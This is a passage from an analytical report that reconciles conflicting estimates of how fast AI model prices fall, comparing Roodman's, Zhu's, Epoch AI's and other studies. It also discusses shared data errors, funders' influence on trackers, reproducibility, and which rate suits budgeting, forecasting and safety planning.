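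7. The interval, and which errors it covers.

It makes sense to ask only then whether the estimates conflict. They can conflict even if their intervals overlap. Suppose two studies of the same thing find log rates of 0.5 and 1.0, each give or take 0.3, with independent errors. The intervals overlap between 0.7 and 0.8, but the difference is 0.5 give or take 0.42 (the square root of 0.3² + 0.3²), a range that excludes zero.

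### Thirteenfold against 1.7-fold

Roodman's price falls thirteenfold a year, a log rate of 2.56. Zhu's hedonic index falls about 1.7-fold a year, a log rate of 0.51. The gap is 2.05 in logs, so Roodman's yearly factor of decline is nearly eight times Zhu's. The table lists the differences in method and how much each is known to matter.

| | Roodman | Zhu | Known effect on the log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
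| Quantity | Cost of answering a question | List price per million tokens | Not measured for the same models |
| Held constant | Score on one benchmark | Capability estimated from 64 benchmarks | Roodman: 4.32 for new scores, 1.55 two years later. Zhu: 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the anchors and the treatment of error |
| Period | Since 2023 | January 2025 to July 2026 | Zhu: about 0.88 in 2025 alone, 0.31 or less with 2024 included |
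| Models | The cheapest option at each score | 496 models | Zhu: 0.46 or 0.84 for the cheapest model above a fixed capability |
| Weights | No usage weights | Equal for every listing | Zhu: usage weights steepen the fall, but only 56 models could be tested |
| Interval | None in the summary | 0.11 to 0.89 | |

Three changes would bring Zhu's rate closer to Roodman's. Following the cheapest model above the higher capability threshold adds 0.33, leaving out the flat months of 2026 adds 0.37, and treating capability estimates as exact adds 0.38. These effects probably overlap, because the same cheap models from 2025 contribute to all three. Even if they didn't overlap, together they would raise the rate only to 1.59, a fivefold yearly fall, and about half the gap would remain.

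Zhu's lower threshold is the median capability of models on sale in January 2025, which the best models had probably reached long before. It is therefore fairer to compare Zhu's rate at that threshold, 0.46, with Roodman's rate for scores that are two years old, 1.55. The gap is 1.1, or a factor of three a year.

Token use could explain some of the remainder. A model's reasoning settings all share one token price, so Zhu's index doesn't change when a newer model reaches the same answer with less text. In the FrontierMath example, using less text made a score cheaper to reach even though tokens became more expensive. But at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, token prices fell faster than the cost of running the test. Nobody has measured which pattern is more common among the models in these two studies.

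The two studies also hold different abilities constant. Zhu used models' answers to individual questions to estimate their ability on each of five benchmarks, and compared these estimates with the capability scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but only 0.10 for chess puzzles. Chess puzzles are one of Roodman's five benchmarks, so the models that reach a given chess score can be quite different from those that reach a given position on Zhu's scale.

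The two estimates are compatible because one tracks the cheapest way to reach a test score and the other tracks list prices in general. But roughly half of the gap between them has no measured explanation. Both datasets are public, so an analyst could recalculate Roodman's rate for January 2025 to July 2026, then repeat the calculation with token prices instead of the cost per question. If the rate then dropped to about 0.8, token use would account for most of the unexplained half.

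### The main price rates in one unit

| Source | What the rate follows | Period | Sample | Log rate of fall | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Token price at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | Six benchmarks, four to nine prices per trend | 3.9 (median), from 2.2 to 6.8 | 50, from 9 to 900 |
| Roodman | Cost per question at a fixed score | Since 2023 | Five benchmarks | 2.56 | 13 |
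| Appenzeller | Token price at a fixed score | November 2021 to November 2024 | Models from three companies | 2.3 | 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | Frontier models on three benchmarks | 1.6 to 2.3 | 5 to 10 |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted price | March 2023 to January 2025 | Text, image and audio models | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Zhu, lowest price | Token price above a fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | The cheapest model each month | 0.46 or 0.84 | 1.6 or 2.3 |
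| Zhu, hedonic index | Token price at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 496 models | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own token price | January 2025 to July 2026 | Models priced in successive months | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Average price paid per input token | 2025 | OpenRouter customers | About 0 | About 1 |

The four steepest rates all follow the cheapest way to reach a benchmark score. Zhu's lowest-price series is similar but falls much more slowly, so the choice between a minimum and an average can't fully explain the difference. The ranges in the table also mean different things. Epoch AI's 9 to 900 is the spread across benchmarks and scores, while Zhu's 1.1 to 2.4 is a statistical interval around one estimate.

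### When agreement is weak evidence

The studies by Gundlach and colleagues and by Zhu may share errors because both use Epoch AI's scores and Artificial Analysis's archived prices. Suppose each study's log rate has a typical error of 0.3 from the shared data and 0.3 from its own choices, for a combined error of about 0.42. Averaging the two rates would reduce the error to 0.37, compared with 0.30 if their errors were fully independent. Adding more studies that use the same data couldn't reduce it below 0.30.

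Shared prices are a concern because few people have checked them. Zhu checked 40 prices by hand against their sources and found no mistakes, but none of the 40 came from the archive, which supplies every month of the main index. Zhu has published a sample of 1,051 price records, nearly all from the archive, for others to check. An error of the same percentage at every date, such as a constant 10% overstatement, would not affect the rate of change.

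Test scores can depend on who runs the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI found the open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. The causes included cut-off answers and lower token limits than the hosts advertised. According to MIRI, hosts' prices for the same model often differ tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues combine Epoch's score with the lowest price on offer, so their data could pair a score from a good host with the price of a worse one. Epoch also found that hosts tend to serve newer models worse. If that was true throughout the period studied, newer models look cheaper for their scores than they are, and the measured fall in price is too steep.

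Zhu's capability scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI, but both use scores collected by Epoch AI. LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences, is the more independent check. Its correlation with Zhu's scale has a magnitude of 0.70 across 69 models, and is weaker partly because LMArena also reflects what people like in a chatbot. Zhu concedes that almost any competent measure of capability would pass both checks.

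### Who pays the trackers

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and other companies have given it model access and tokens. A company that supplies access can still affect what METR can test and publish, as Anthropic's redactions did. METR labels each evaluation as a partnership or as having no company involvement, and it gave the second label to its tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

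Epoch AI has received money from two of the companies whose models it compares. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the ECI. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems and solutions. That access could help OpenAI's models reach high scores cheaply, and FrontierMath is one of Roodman's five benchmarks. Costs on his mathematics benchmarks fall 16-fold to 19-fold a year, compared with thirteenfold overall. But if the overall rate is a simple average of the five log rates, leaving out FrontierMath would lower it only to about twelvefold.

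Artificial Analysis sells its analysis to businesses, including AI developers. Its index has to stay credible to be worth buying, but the company's commercial interests are still tied to the industry it ranks. Ramp sells software for tracking AI spending, so concern about AI bills could help it find customers. It has little reason to falsify its customers' payment data, but it has more freedom to choose which results to publicise. For example, the 41% fall it reports in the effective price is measured from the highest month of 2026.

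Zhu reports no external funding or competing interests, which removes one source of bias. But Zhu works alone, with fewer colleagues to catch mistakes. In the first version, Zhu mistook a change of data source in August for a steep fall in prices.

Readers can ask how a funder or a commercial interest could change any tracker's number, for example through early access to test questions, a right to remove findings, or the choice of which models to test. They can then look for a result that isn't exposed to that influence, such as the calculation that excludes FrontierMath.

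### Practices that make errors easier to find

Readers can trust a number more if they can recalculate it, see which decisions were made before the results were known, and find out how much other choices would have changed it. The main trackers make these checks possible to different degrees.

| | Open data and code | Rules fixed in advance | Published revisions | Alternative results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
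| Zhu | Both, with one command that recalculates every figure | Registered plan and a public log of departures | Rate lowered from 0.73 to 0.51, claim about task prices withdrawn | Six combinations of anchors and error treatment |
| Epoch AI | Both, for Roodman's study | Main forecast period in the acceleration study | New ECI method, corrected FrontierMath | Separate price rates by benchmark and age of score |
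| METR | Some tasks are private | Usual rule on cheating, but no rigid rule for choosing tasks | Old and new suites side by side, correction to curve fitting | Horizons under different curves, tasks and rules on cheating |
| Artificial Analysis | Published method, but researchers recover past prices from web archives | Weights set for each version | Numbered versions of the index | Separate scores for each test |

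Open data has helped readers compare Roodman and Zhu. Because Roodman released the list of models on the cost frontier, Zhu could show that only 14 of the 87 had a price per task. Without that list, readers might have taken Zhu's per-task result as evidence against Roodman's.

Fixing rules in advance is useful even if the researcher later breaks them. Zhu's rule for August 2026 depended on how much of that month's movement came from older models that had been missing from the data. The share was 12%, so under the rule Zhu would have kept the month and the rate of 0.73. Zhu overruled it because nearly every listing had changed with the source, a problem the rule didn't test for. Readers can judge that decision from the public log. Zhu also lists the analyses added after the first version, including the lowest-price series and the split between price and capability. These later additions have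 less protection against selective reporting.

Rerunning a study's code does not correct errors in its data. Anyone can rerun Zhu's code and get 0.51, but if the benchmark scores are inflated, they will all get the same wrong answer. Auditing the benchmarks is more useful here, because correcting the scores improves every study that uses them. Epoch AI has started an initiative to do this, as Elliot Stewart reported in its newsletter in October 2026.

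### Which source for which purpose?

Someone setting a budget needs to know what their own tasks cost, because a published trend is a poor guide to a particular bill. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis's tests cost $3.69 per task with Claude Fable 5.1, up from $3.14 with Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut a cache price by 75%. The same article reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year. If a company's use grew 25-fold, its bill would nearly double if its price per token fell thirteenfold, but would rise about 23-fold if it kept the same model and the price fell only 7%.

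Pplware reports Epoch AI's warning that real users save less because they don't constantly switch to the cheapest model. But a buyer who switches once a year still gets the full thirteenfold price drop from one year to the next, if the trend holds. Between switches, this buyer keeps paying the January price while the cheapest available price falls, and so pays on average about 2.8 times as much over the year as one who switches continuously.

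Zhu's hedonic index is the most suitable published method for a national price statistic, provided that customers' actual spending replaces its list prices and equal weights. An agency would also have to measure the capability of ordinary models better, because a survey of the whole market depends on them. Laboratories and leaderboards test the best models most often, so the typical standard error in Zhu's capability estimates is 0.19 for the weakest fifth of models and 0.08 for the strongest fifth.

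A forecast of capability should use a long series, such as the ECI from a single fit or METR's horizons, rather than the latest record. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy." The interval covers 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

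Forecasters also need to decide whether spending will keep rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scores on GPQA Diamond improve only about half as fast when the cost of the test stays fixed. Extending the ordinary trend therefore assumes that developers and users will keep paying more for each answer. Progress depended much less on rising spending in mathematics and software engineering, so one correction won't suit every benchmark. Records of real work are useful for checking these forecasts, but they cover only companies that publish them. Naam's critique of METR's trend, for example, uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less detail than OpenAI.

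For a safety decision, underestimating a model can do more harm than overestimating it, so the upper end of an estimate's interval matters more than the most likely value. For the same reason, a model's score with the best available software matters more than its score on a neutral harness. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter and 62.7% on the neutral harness. Direct tests of the dangerous ability, such as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, are more relevant than a general index.

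Safety planners also need to know how soon other people will be able to afford a dangerous ability. The rate for the cheapest model is the right one for this, because an attacker has no reason to pay the market's average price. Suppose a harmful task costs $10,000 with the first model that can do it. A year later, it would cost about $770 at Roodman's average rate, or less if the price fell as fast as it does for newly reached scores. At Zhu's hedonic rate, it would cost about $6,000.
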